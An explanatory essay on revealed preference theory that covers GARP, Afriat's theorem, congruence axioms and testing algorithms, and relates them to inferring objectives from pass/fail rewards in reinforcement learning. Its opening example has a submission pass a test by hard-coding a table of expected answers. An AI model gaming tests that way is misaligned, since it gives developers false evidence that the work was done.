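# Revealed preference tests and what end-of-episode rewards can show about an intended objective

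## What does it mean to infer an objective from choices or scores?

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. An economist looks at a shopper's purchases and the prices at the time, and asks whether a stable set of preferences could have produced those purchases, and what those preferences would have to be. Computer scientists face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They can have much less evidence to work with, because the program may receive only one number at the end of a whole task, often just pass or fail, to represent what somebody wanted.

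Suppose an examiner asks for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and marks each submission pass or fail. Anna's program is twelve lines long and sorts any list. Ben's is thirty lines long and crashes on the empty list. Anna passes and Ben fails. An outsider who sees only the programs and the marks will probably guess that the examiner wants correct sorting, but the marks would also fit an examiner who prefers short programs or cares only about empty lists. Carla then submits a forty-line program with no sorting method, only a table of the right answers to the examiner's test lists, including the empty one, and she passes. Her pass rules out the preference for short programs. It also conflicts with the guess about correct sorting, because an examiner who wanted sorting and never erred would have failed her. To keep that guess, the outsider must assume that the examiner judges by a handful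 of tests that can miss faults, whereas the guess about empty lists fits all three marks without any added assumption.

Developers train language models on marks of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that training, uses the term "verifiable reward" for a signal that a program can compute by checking the answer, such as whether a code patch passes the tests. In *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training models that act as software agents, the basic reward is +1 only if the final patch passes a hidden test suite. Its developers concede that the score cannot show whether a fix is robust or lucky, which is the same difficulty an outsider has with Anna and Carla.

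### Choices, preferences and utility

Choice data list the options available on each occasion and the one the person chose. A preference relation is a ranking of the options. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, require that any two options be comparable and that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A utility function U assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. It rationalizes a set of choices if, on every occasion, the chosen option scores at least as high as every available option.

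Suppose someone picks tea from a menu of tea and coffee, and coffee from a menu of coffee and water. The utilities 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water rationalize both choices. So do 100, 2 and 1. The choices give no reason to prefer either set of numbers, because both rank the drinks in the same order and a choice from a menu can reflect only that order. Economists call this ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes how much better one option is than another, relative to other differences.

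The distinction matters once outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the same person can choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss that yields tea or water. Under the first set of numbers, the coin toss is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average, the same as coffee. Under the second, it is worth 50.5, while coffee is still worth 2. Two utility functions can therefore rank all certain outcomes the same way but rank gambles differently. If a person ranks gambles by their average utility, choices among gambles can determine the numbers except for the zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Reinforcement learning nearly always works with averages over random events, so it needs cardinal utility.

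### Episodes, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that unfold over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment and chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

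An episode, or trajectory, is one run from the first state to the last, including the actions taken. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted if the model includes a discount factor. If a three-step episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's.

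Text generation fits this scheme fairly naturally. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward comes only at the end of the episode, when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

An outcome reward is a single number given for a whole episode after it ends. In chess, Rawat and Rust give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A process reward is a separate number for each step. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines the two in training models to reason, notes that outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but carry no direct information about which intermediate steps were useful. It adds that process rewards supply that information, but usually come from another trained model, which can be biased or open to exploitation. *Orchard*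 uses "process reward" differently, for one number between 0 and 1 that a language model assigns to the entire run for good working habits, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug. Because this is a single score, it doesn't show which steps earned it.

### Evidence from choosing and evidence from judging

Purchases and exam marks are both records from which someone might infer an objective, but they are not evidence about the same thing.

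A choice is indirect evidence of what a person wants, because people act on their beliefs as well as their desires. A driver who takes the slow coastal road may enjoy the view, or may not know about the motorway. Rawat and Rust therefore treat choices as maximizing expected reward given the person's beliefs about what each action will bring. Getting those beliefs wrong leads to mistaken conclusions about the reward.

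A score is evidence of the standard the judge applied, but not direct evidence of what the scored party was trying to do. The outsider can learn something about the examiner from Carla's pass mark and something about Carla from her table of answers, but would be wrong to conclude from the table that the examiner wanted tables. Training a model on outcome rewards produces both kinds of record. The scores are evidence of what the developers were asking for, while the model's later behaviour is evidence of the objective it has learned.

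Comparisons share features with both choices and scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at alternative answers from a language model and say which is better. Developers fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Each judgment has the form of a choice, but it belongs with the scores because the judge doesn't have to bear the consequences of the winning answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this method and considers the resulting reward signal at best a proxy for the true objective.

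A proxy can differ from the intended objective before any learning takes place. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes automatic judges for agents that operate websites. The judges pass or fail an agent based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. To make this workable, the designers assume that a user who wants a restaurant table does not mind which booking platform the agent uses, unless the request specifies one. The assumption is sensible, but anyone who infers the user's wishes from these verdicts will be inferring the designers' assumption as well as what the user wanted.

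Inferring an objective from choices or scores requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how the objective produces the observed choices or judgements, including errors. The outsider's remark that "tests miss things" was a vague choice model. The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* uses. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers that answer about 73 percent of the time.

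### Three questions about any record

One question is whether any objective fits the record at all. A hypothesis is testable on a kind of data if some possible data of that kind would contradict it. "The examiner wants short programs and marks without error" is testable on marks, and Carla's pass refuted it. "The examiner wants something" is untestable because no data could contradict it.

If one objective fits the data, others may fit too. An objective is identified if unlimited data of a given kind leave a single candidate, and partially identified if they leave a set of candidates. The definition assumes unlimited data to exclude uncertainty that more observations would remove. With only two menus on record, we do not know how the tea drinker ranks lemonade, but another menu would settle it. No number of menus would settle whether tea is worth 3 or 100. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse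 Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful for such data, and that one should instead estimate the whole set of functions that fit.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred objective is used. In one case from Rawat and Rust's survey, Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in order to recommend routes, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 percent. For that purpose, two reward functions that rank the available routes alike work equally well. In another case, economists used data from Denmark's car market, where new cars were taxed very heavily, to predict what would happen under lower taxes, which had almost no precedent in the data. Here the ambiguity could cause serious errors, because two accounts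 of what Danish drivers want might both fit everything they did under the old tax but predict different behaviour under a new one. Other ambiguities are harmless by construction, such as potential shaping, which adjusts the rewards of single steps without changing optimal behaviour.

### Why the record alone is never enough

A constant utility function rationalizes every possible set of choices. If U equals 7 for every option, each chosen option scores at least as high as each rejected one, which is all the definition of "rationalize" requires. Dziewulski and colleagues conclude that, without further restrictions, the economic hypothesis that people maximize utility has no testable implications.

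The problem remains even when the choices look incoherent. Suppose the tea drinker is offered a third menu, tea or water, and chooses water. Now tea must score at least as high as coffee, coffee at least as high as water, and water at least as high as tea, so all three drinks must have equal scores. Under the definition, these choices describe a person who does not care what they drink. They are contradictory only if we rule out indifference in advance.

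For purchases, economists usually do this by assuming that more is better. Krishnamurthy requires utility to rise whenever the amount of any good rises, and notes that this excludes the constant function. Together with prices, this assumption limits how a utility function can rank baskets. A shopper who bought one basket when another was strictly cheaper could have bought the cheaper basket plus a little more of everything, so she must rank the basket she bought strictly higher. Afriat's theorem gives the exact conditions under which a finite set of purchases is consistent with the assumption.

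In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal even when episodes differ in length. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier papers often make the point with a constant reward. But if episodes differ in length, a nonzero constant can favour some policies over others. With a reward of 1 per step, a run of ten steps returns 10 and a run of five returns 5, so the reward favours longer episodes.

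If the marks reflect the examiner's objective at all, a constant objective cannot explain why Anna passed and Ben failed, though it can explain any choice. But the objective could be the list of marks itself: 1 for Anna's program, 0 for Ben's and 1 for Carla's. This explanation is equally empty. It fits any marks, provided the examiner never gives the same program two different marks, and it implies nothing about a fourth program. So inferring an objective from scores also requires a restriction, though of a different kind, one that ties the value of an episode to something it shares with other episodes. A common restriction is that the value must be a sum of rewards for single steps.

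### Origins in economics and computer science

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Under his weak axiom, a consumer who reveals a preference for one bundle of goods over another should not elsewhere reveal the opposite (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, 2019). In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which also rules out longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both men assumed that the economist could observe what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income (her entire demand function), but no one has such data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases, using a slightly weaker condition than Houthakker's. Hal Varian later named that condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It rules out any chain of revealed preferences that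 leads back to its start and includes at least one strict preference.

Computer scientists took up the problem some thirty years after Afriat. They wanted machines to perform tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward, and hoped to infer the reward from expert behaviour instead. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for doing this. It assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which rewards would make it so. Far too many rewards would, a problem the paper called degeneracy, so it proposed a heuristic for choosing among them, which favoured rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to Russell's earlier *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and add that even perfect information about optimal behaviour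 does not remove it.

The economists began by testing whether choices could come from maximizing a utility function, while Ng and Russell assumed optimal behavior and went straight to identifying the objective. Krishnamurthy follows the economists' order. In his example, a radar adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking, and an opponent sees only how it responds. The opponent first uses Afriat's theorem to check whether the responses are consistent with maximizing any utility function, and estimates a set of utility functions only if they are.

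## When can a finite set of choices be explained by a utility function?

A shopper who always wants more cannot be indifferent between all baskets, so her purchases can contradict the claim that she maximizes a utility function. An economist tests this claim by comparing what each basket cost with what the other recorded baskets would have cost at the same prices.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose the record covers T shopping trips. On trip t the shopper faces a list of prices pₜ and buys a bundle xₜ, which is a list of quantities. Any bundle x would cost pₜ·x at those prices, which is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. At prices (2, 1), for example, the bundle (4, 2) costs 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. The economist treats the amount the shopper spent on each trip as her budget for that trip.

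The bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if she bought xₜ when she could have afforded xₛ (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ). The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less than xₜ, leaving her money for a little more of everything. So any utility function that rationalizes her purchases and increases with quantity must satisfy U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ) for every direct preference and U(xₜ) > U(xₛ) for every strict one.

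Suppose a shopper buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each time, she spends 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. For an increasing utility function U, the first choice requires U(4, 2) > U(2, 4) and the second requires the reverse, so no such function rationalizes both choices. The quantities are also odd, since she buys more of each good when its price is higher.

Another shopper buys (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2). She spends 10 on (3, 4), when she could have bought (4, 1) for 9. She spends 6 on (4, 1), when (3, 4) would have cost 11, so she could not have afforded it. To explain her choices, a utility function only has to satisfy U(3, 4) > U(4, 1), and many functions do.

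### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

With three or more shopping trips, a chain of purchases can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. The three classic axioms differ in whether they cover chains and in how they treat ties.

| Axiom | What it forbids | What it characterizes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (WARP) | Two different bundles, each directly revealed preferred to the other | Consistency between pairs of purchases; enough for a utility function if there are only two goods |
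| Strong (SARP) | A chain of direct preferences that passes through different bundles and returns to its start | Maximizing a utility function that has a single best bundle in every budget |
| Generalized (GARP) | A chain of direct preferences that returns to its start and has at least one strict link | Maximizing an increasing utility function, with ties allowed |

SARP and GARP differ in how they treat ties. Suppose a shopper with 5 to spend at prices (1, 1) buys (2, 3) one week and (3, 2) the next. Each bundle is directly revealed preferred to the other, so she violates both WARP and SARP. But neither preference is strict, so she satisfies GARP, and the utility function that adds the two quantities rationalizes both purchases.

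Chains are what separate the weak axiom from the other two. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, give an example with three goods:

| Trip | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of trip 1's bundle | Cost of trip 2's bundle | Cost of trip 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 1) | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) | 25 | 22 | 13 |
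| 3 | (1, 5, 4) | (1, 1, 4) | 13 | 25 | 22 |

Trip 1's bundle is strictly revealed preferred to trip 2's, trip 2's to trip 3's, and trip 3's to trip 1's. An increasing utility function that explained all three choices would have to rank trip 1's bundle above itself. Any two of the trips are consistent on their own.

Aguiar and colleagues study the pairwise version of GARP, which forbids only cycles of two (they call it WGARP, while some other economists call it WARP). They replace the utility function with a preference function r(x, y), which assigns a number to each pair of bundles and is positive when x is better than y. A finite record of choices satisfies the pairwise axiom exactly when it can be rationalized by a preference function that increases with x and never ranks both x above y and y above x. Ordinary utility is the special case r(x, y) = U(x) − U(y), which also rules out longer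 cycles. A household that settles each comparison by majority vote may not have preferences of that form. It can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even if every member's own preferences are consistent.

Rose proved in 1958 that with only two goods, any record containing a longer cycle also contains a conflict between two purchases, so checking pairs is enough. For more goods, *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, gives the exact condition under which WARP and SARP are equivalent. When each price list is divided by the amount spent, any three of the resulting lists must include one that is at least as high in every entry as some weighted average of the other two, or at least as low in every entry. The prices in the table necessarily fail this condition. Experimenters can also choose budgets for which WARP and SARP are not equivalent. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026),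 each subject made 50 choices from three-dimensional budgets, which let the researchers distinguish failures of transitivity from failures of completeness.

### Afriat's theorem

GARP is plainly necessary for an increasing utility function. Afriat's contribution was to show that it is also sufficient. His theorem, in the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, states that for any finite record of purchases at positive prices the following are equivalent:

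1. A locally non-satiated preference relation rationalizes the record. (Locally non-satiated means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is a better one.)
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per trip, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the record.

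Three of the implications in this cycle have short proofs. Condition 4 implies condition 1 because, if utility is strictly increasing, adding a small amount of any good to a bundle gives a nearby bundle with higher utility.

Condition 1 implies GARP. Suppose xₛ was strictly cheaper than xₜ on trip t. Then the shopper could also have afforded any bundle close enough to xₛ, and at least one of these, z, is better than xₛ. Since she chose xₜ when she could have had z, xₜ is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than xₛ. A chain that violates GARP ends at the bundle where it started. Each link leads to a bundle that is no better, and one leads to a bundle that is strictly worse, so the starting bundle would have to be strictly worse than itself, which is impossible.

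To get from condition 3 to condition 4, Afriat built the utility function directly:

U(x) = min over t of [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)]

Each expression in the brackets is a linear function of x that increases with every good. U is the minimum of finitely many such functions, so it is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. It also rationalizes the purchases. At xₜ, the expression for trip t equals uₜ, and by the inequalities in condition 3 no other trip's expression is lower, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. If the shopper could have afforded y on trip t, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) ≤ 0. The expression for trip t is then at most uₜ at y, so U(y) ≤ uₜ = U(xₜ).

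The shopper who passed the test makes a convenient example. Call her purchase of (3, 4) trip 1 and her purchase of (4, 1) trip 2. Since (4, 1) was cheaper by 1 on trip 1, and (3, 4) was dearer by 5 on trip 2, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 5λ₂. The numbers u₁ = 10, u₂ = 9 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. For a bundle with quantities a and b, they give

U(a, b) = min(2a + b, a + 2b + 3)

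This function assigns 10 to (3, 4) and 9 to (4, 1). On trip 1 she could afford only bundles with 2a + b ≤ 10, so none scores above 10. On trip 2 she could afford only bundles with a + 2b ≤ 6, so none scores above 9. Other bundles tie with her choices. For example, (4, 2) also cost 10 on trip 1 and scores 10. Many other functions would also explain her choices.

### How GARP yields the Afriat numbers

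The hard step is showing that GARP implies the numbers in condition 3 exist. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, give a short argument by induction. If a(t, s) denotes the gap pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ), the inequalities become uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ a(t, s). The gap is negative if xₛ would have been strictly cheaper than the bundle bought on trip t.

Suppose first that no gap between different trips is zero. Then on some trip, every other recorded bundle was too expensive. Otherwise, we could start at any trip, move to one whose bundle was strictly cheaper at the current trip's prices, and repeat until we returned to a trip already visited. That would be a strict cycle, which GARP forbids.

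We set this trip aside, call it trip n, and suppose we already have numbers for all the others. We choose uₙ low enough that uₙ ≤ uₜ + λₜ a(t, n) for every other trip t. Because the gaps a(n, t) are all positive, we can then choose λₙ large enough that uₜ ≤ uₙ + λₙ a(n, t) for every such t. For the passing shopper, we set aside trip 2. If u₁ = 10 and λ₁ = 1, u₂ can be any number up to 9, and if we choose u₂ = 9, λ₂ can be any number that is at least 1/5.

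This fails when trip t ties with trip n, because if a(n, t) = 0, raising λₙ has no effect and the inequality reduces to uₜ ≤ uₙ. Fostel and colleagues therefore change the smaller problem before solving it. For every such t, they replace each a(s, t) with the smaller of a(s, t) and a(s, n), which keeps uₜ low enough to satisfy the reduced inequality. The altered gaps still satisfy GARP, because any forbidden cycle among them could be rerouted through trip n to make a forbidden cycle in the original record.

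The proof needs the multipliers λₜ. Suppose we write the first price list of the shopper who passes the test in a currency worth a fifth as much, and her second in one worth five times as much. The prices become (10, 5) and (0.2, 0.4), and the gaps change from −1 and 5 to −5 and 1. She bought the same bundles out of the same budgets, but with both multipliers equal to 1 the inequalities would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 1, which is impossible. Setting λ₁ = 1/5 and λ₂ = 5 restores the original gaps. Varian interpreted λₜ as the marginal utility of income on trip t, which is the utility an extra unit of money would bring.

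Fostel and colleagues describe the same fact using a graph in which each trip is a point and each gap is the weight of an arrow from one point to another. GARP excludes cycles in which no arrow has a positive weight and at least one has a negative weight. It allows a cycle with a negative total if at least one weight is positive, as with −5 and 1. Afriat's theorem amounts to the claim that if GARP holds, we can choose a positive number for each point and multiply the weights of the arrows leaving it by that number, so that no cycle has a negative total.

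### Why concavity and continuity are free

Surprisingly, condition 1 implies condition 4. If any locally non-satiated preference, however jagged, rationalizes a finite record, then so does a continuous and concave utility function. A finite set of purchases at ordinary prices therefore cannot contradict concavity or continuity without also contradicting utility maximization.

A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always has at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, explain why purchases cannot refute concavity. In their example, a shopper buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and ranks the bundles in that order. If we assign them utilities of 10, 1 and 0, no concave function with these values can explain her purchases.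 The bundle (3, 1) is halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), so its utility would have to be at least 5. But at prices (2, 2) it costs 8, the same as the bundle (2, 2) she bought instead, which has a utility of only 1.

The values 3/4, 1/2 and 0 express the same ranking, but the halfway bundle now needs a utility of only 3/8, which is below 1/2. Polisson and Renou prove that such a relabelling always exists for a finite record. They make each step up the ranking smaller than the last, by a factor small enough to satisfy every recorded comparison at once.

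The argument depends on choices giving only ordinal information. Some models, such as expected utility, fix the utilities except for their zero point and unit. Shifting or stretching the scale then leaves the ratios between differences in utility unchanged, so it cannot make a non-concave utility function concave, and concavity has testable consequences.

Geometrically, a shopper whose indifference curve has a dent will never buy a bundle inside the dent when her budget line is straight, because some affordable bundle to one side is better. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness."

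Choices that satisfy SARP can still rule out a smooth utility function. Suppose someone buys (2, 2) at prices (2, 1) and again at prices (1, 2). Her choices satisfy SARP because they include only one bundle. But a smooth indifference curve has only one slope at (2, 2), and the two price ratios require different slopes, so her indifference curve must have a kink there. Dziewulski and colleagues report that SARP becomes sufficient for an infinitely differentiable utility function if different prices always go with different bundles.

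### Curved budgets and endless records

Real prices often include bulk discounts, surcharges or rationing, so budget lines are not always straight. Forges and Minelli (2009) allowed for this by replacing the price list with a price function gₜ(x), the total cost of bundle x on trip t. GARP, with costs calculated from gₜ, is still necessary and sufficient for a continuous and strictly increasing utility function to explain the choices. Afriat's formula also still works, with gₜ(x) − gₜ(xₜ) in place of pₜ·(x − xₜ). However, there may be no concave utility function that explains the choices, or even one with convex preferences, under which a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of them.

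A record of choices can pass GARP and still rule out convex preferences. For example, a shopper with 6 to spend at prices (1, 1) buys (6, 0) one week and (0, 6) the next. In the third week, prices are (1, 2) and the shop limits each customer to four units of the first good. She has 9 to spend and buys (1, 4). Her first two purchases are each strictly revealed preferred to (1, 4), which would have cost only 5 in those weeks. In the third week she could not have bought (6, 0), because of the ration, or (0, 6), which would have cost 12, so her choices contain no cycle that GARP forbids. But convex preferences would make the mixture (3, 3) at least as good as the worse of (6, 0) and (0, 6), and therefore better than (1, 4). She could have bought (3, 3) for exactly 9 in the third week, so her choice of (1, 4) is inconsistent with convex preferences.

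Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give an exact test for convex preferences in such cases. A direct check would examine every subset of the options known to be strictly better than something else, and each such option doubles the number of subsets. Their algorithm needs at most one check per option. They also prove that GARP is sufficient on its own if mixing two unaffordable bundles never produces an affordable one. Straight budgets always meet this condition, but the rationed budget does not, because (3, 3) is a mixture of two bundles she could not have bought.

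Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proved that GARP is necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function with convex preferences to explain a record of purchases, even if the record is infinite. So if an infinite record is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite part of it violates GARP. But an infinite record can satisfy GARP and still rule out every continuous utility function, which cannot happen with a finite record.

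Dziewulski and colleagues adapt one of Reny's examples. On trip 1, a shopper buys (1, 0) at prices (1, 1). On each later trip t = 2, 3, 4, …, she buys (3/t, 1 − 2/t) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase after the first costs more than any earlier bundle would have cost on the same trip, so her utility must rise with every trip. The bundles approach (0, 1). But she could have bought (0, 1) on trip 1, so its utility is no higher than that of (1, 0), the worst bundle she bought. Her utility must therefore drop suddenly at the limit, so no continuous utility function can explain the whole record, although one can explain any finite part of it.

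Reny's proof also doesn't use the multipliers. Reny defines the utility of a bundle x using chains of purchases. In each chain, x was affordable when the shopper bought the first bundle, that bundle was affordable when she bought the second, and so on. The gaps along a chain are all zero or negative, and the utility of x is the lowest total of these gaps over all chains. GARP ensures that the gaps in any loop add up to zero, so the total cannot fall without limit when the record is finite. For the shopper who passes the test, this gives 0 for (3, 4) and −1 for (4, 1), the same difference as before. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) extends results of this kind to data sets of any size in certain infinite-dimensional spaces.

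### Running the test

The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of trips, so nobody checks GARP by listing them. The standard procedure, due to Varian, has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from trip t to trip s whenever pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and mark the arrow as strict if the inequality is strict.
2. Take the transitive closure: add an arrow from t to s whenever a chain of arrows already leads from t to s.
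3. Look for a pair of trips with an arrow from t to s in the closure and a strict arrow from s to t in the original graph. If there is one, the record violates GARP. If not, it passes.

In the three-good example, step 1 gives strict arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Step 2 adds an arrow from 1 to 3, by way of 2. The record fails at step 3 because it has both that arrow and the strict arrow from 3 to 1.

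Computing the closure takes the most work, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of trips. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma avoid this step by using a standard algorithm to sort the trips into groups within which every trip can reach every other by following arrows. A strict arrow is part of a forbidden cycle exactly when it lies inside a group, because only then does a path lead back from its end to its start. The sorting takes quadratic time, so a thousand trips require on the order of a million operations instead of a billion. They also proved that no method can bring the growth below n log n for n trips.

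Linear programming gives another test. The unknowns are the Afriat numbers uₜ and λₜ for each trip, and the constraints are uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) and λₜ ≥ 1. Requiring λₜ ≥ 1 instead of λₜ > 0 doesn't change whether a solution exists, since multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant preserves the inequalities. The test maximizes nothing and only checks whether the constraints have a solution. For the shopper who failed, the constraints include u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive multipliers.

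The linear program is slower than the graph method, but when it succeeds it also supplies a utility function. The inductive proof by Fostel and colleagues also supplies one, in cubic time. Each test gives only a pass or a fail. A pass is weak evidence if almost any purchases would have passed. Economists measure how severe a failure is with the critical cost efficiency index. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that this index equals 1 for a record that satisfies GARP.

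### Choices from arbitrary menus

The inference from "strictly cheaper" to "strictly worse" assumes that the shopper can spend her change, so it can fail if goods come only in whole units. Suppose she buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). On each trip the other good was cheaper, so she violates GARP. Yet she may care only about how many units she gets. Her choices would then maximize her utility, because on each trip she could afford only one unit in total, even if she bought the cheaper good. Dziewulski and colleagues, following Polisson and Quah, note that GARP becomes valid again if she can also spend money on some divisible good, even one that the economist doesn't observe.

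Many choices involve no prices, only a menu of separate options. Richter's theorem of 1966 is the classic result for these choices. Richter assumed that the observer knows, for each menu B, the whole set c(B) of options the person finds acceptable. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) say that a preference relation strictly rationalizes such data if, for every menu B, c(B) is exactly the set of best options. This is more demanding than ordinary rationalization, which allows an option left out of c(B) to be just as good as those in it.

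Richter's condition is the congruence axiom. An option x is directly revealed preferred to y if x is acceptable on some menu that includes y, and revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x to y. The axiom requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, and y is acceptable on a menu that also offers x, then x is acceptable on that menu too. Richter proved that some preference relation strictly rationalizes the data if and only if the data satisfy this axiom.

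The congruence axiom is necessary for a utility function to explain the choices. If a chain leads from x to y, then x is at least as good as y, so x must be among the best options on any menu that contains x and has y among its best. The axiom is also sufficient when the number of options is finite, because we can construct a utility function by counting. Let U(x) be the number of options to which x is revealed preferred, including x itself. If x is acceptable on a menu that also contains z, then x is revealed preferred to z and to everything below z, so U(x) ≥ U(z). If z is not acceptable on that menu, the congruence axiom implies that no chain leads from z back to x. The count for U(x) then includes x, but the count for U(z) doesn't, so U(x) > U(z). The acceptable options on each menu are therefore exactly the ones with the highest utility.

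Suppose a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, and only the chosen drink is acceptable on each menu. If we count each drink as revealed preferred to itself, tea is revealed preferred to three drinks, coffee to two and water to one, so their utilities are 3, 2 and 1. If the person also picks water over tea, the choices violate congruence. Tea is revealed preferred to water through coffee, so congruence requires tea to be acceptable on the menu of tea and water, but only water is.

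Usually, though, an observer sees only one choice per menu and doesn't know whether the person would have been equally happy with something else. If ties are allowed, total indifference again rationalizes every record. Without knowing the sets c(B), the observer can't test the congruence axiom.

One remedy is to assume that the person is never indifferent between different options. Each choice then shows a strict preference, and a utility function exists for a finite record exactly when no chain of choices through different options returns to its start. This restores a test, but it relies on an assumption that the choices cannot support. Someone who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu will fail the test, even if they simply like both drinks equally.

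Nishimura and colleagues offer a less drastic remedy. They add a dominance order, which is a list of comparisons the observer assumes in advance, such as that a large cup is better than a small cup of the same drink. Choosing x from a menu then reveals a strict preference for x over anything that some option on the menu strictly dominates. Some preference relation both respects the dominance order and rationalizes the choices exactly when no chain of choices and assumed comparisons returns to its start with a strict step along the way. The theorem requires no structure on the menus, and the condition reduces to GARP when the dominance order is "more of every good".

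Two observed choices can be enough to rule out every utility function that prefers a large cup of a drink to a small cup of the same drink, even if ties are allowed. Suppose someone picks a small tea over a large coffee, and on another day a small coffee over a large tea. To explain both choices, such a function would have to rank the small tea at least as high as the large coffee, the large coffee above the small coffee, the small coffee at least as high as the large tea, and the large tea above the small tea, so the small tea would rank above itself.

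Even a single choice can be inconsistent if the utility function must respect a strong enough dominance order. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a person who divides her money between two assets. One costs 2 per unit of payout and pays if a fair coin lands heads. The other costs 1 and pays if it lands tails. She buys one unit of the heads asset. A single purchase always satisfies GARP, so some increasing utility function rationalizes it. But for the same money she could have bought two units of the tails asset, which would pay twice as much with the same probability. If we assume that nobody prefers a smaller prize at the same odds, her purchase fails the test.

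## How much behaviour does the test rule out?

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, so a shopper who fills her basket at random will pass on her first trip, and she may still pass after ten trips. An economist therefore learns less from a pass the more often someone with no stable preferences would have passed on the same budgets.

### Random choice as a benchmark

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. To calculate it, an economist has to specify how people choose if they are not maximizing utility. Gary Becker suggested in 1962 that they might choose at random from their budget lines. Following Becker, *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) measures power as the probability that choices drawn uniformly from the budget lines violate GARP.

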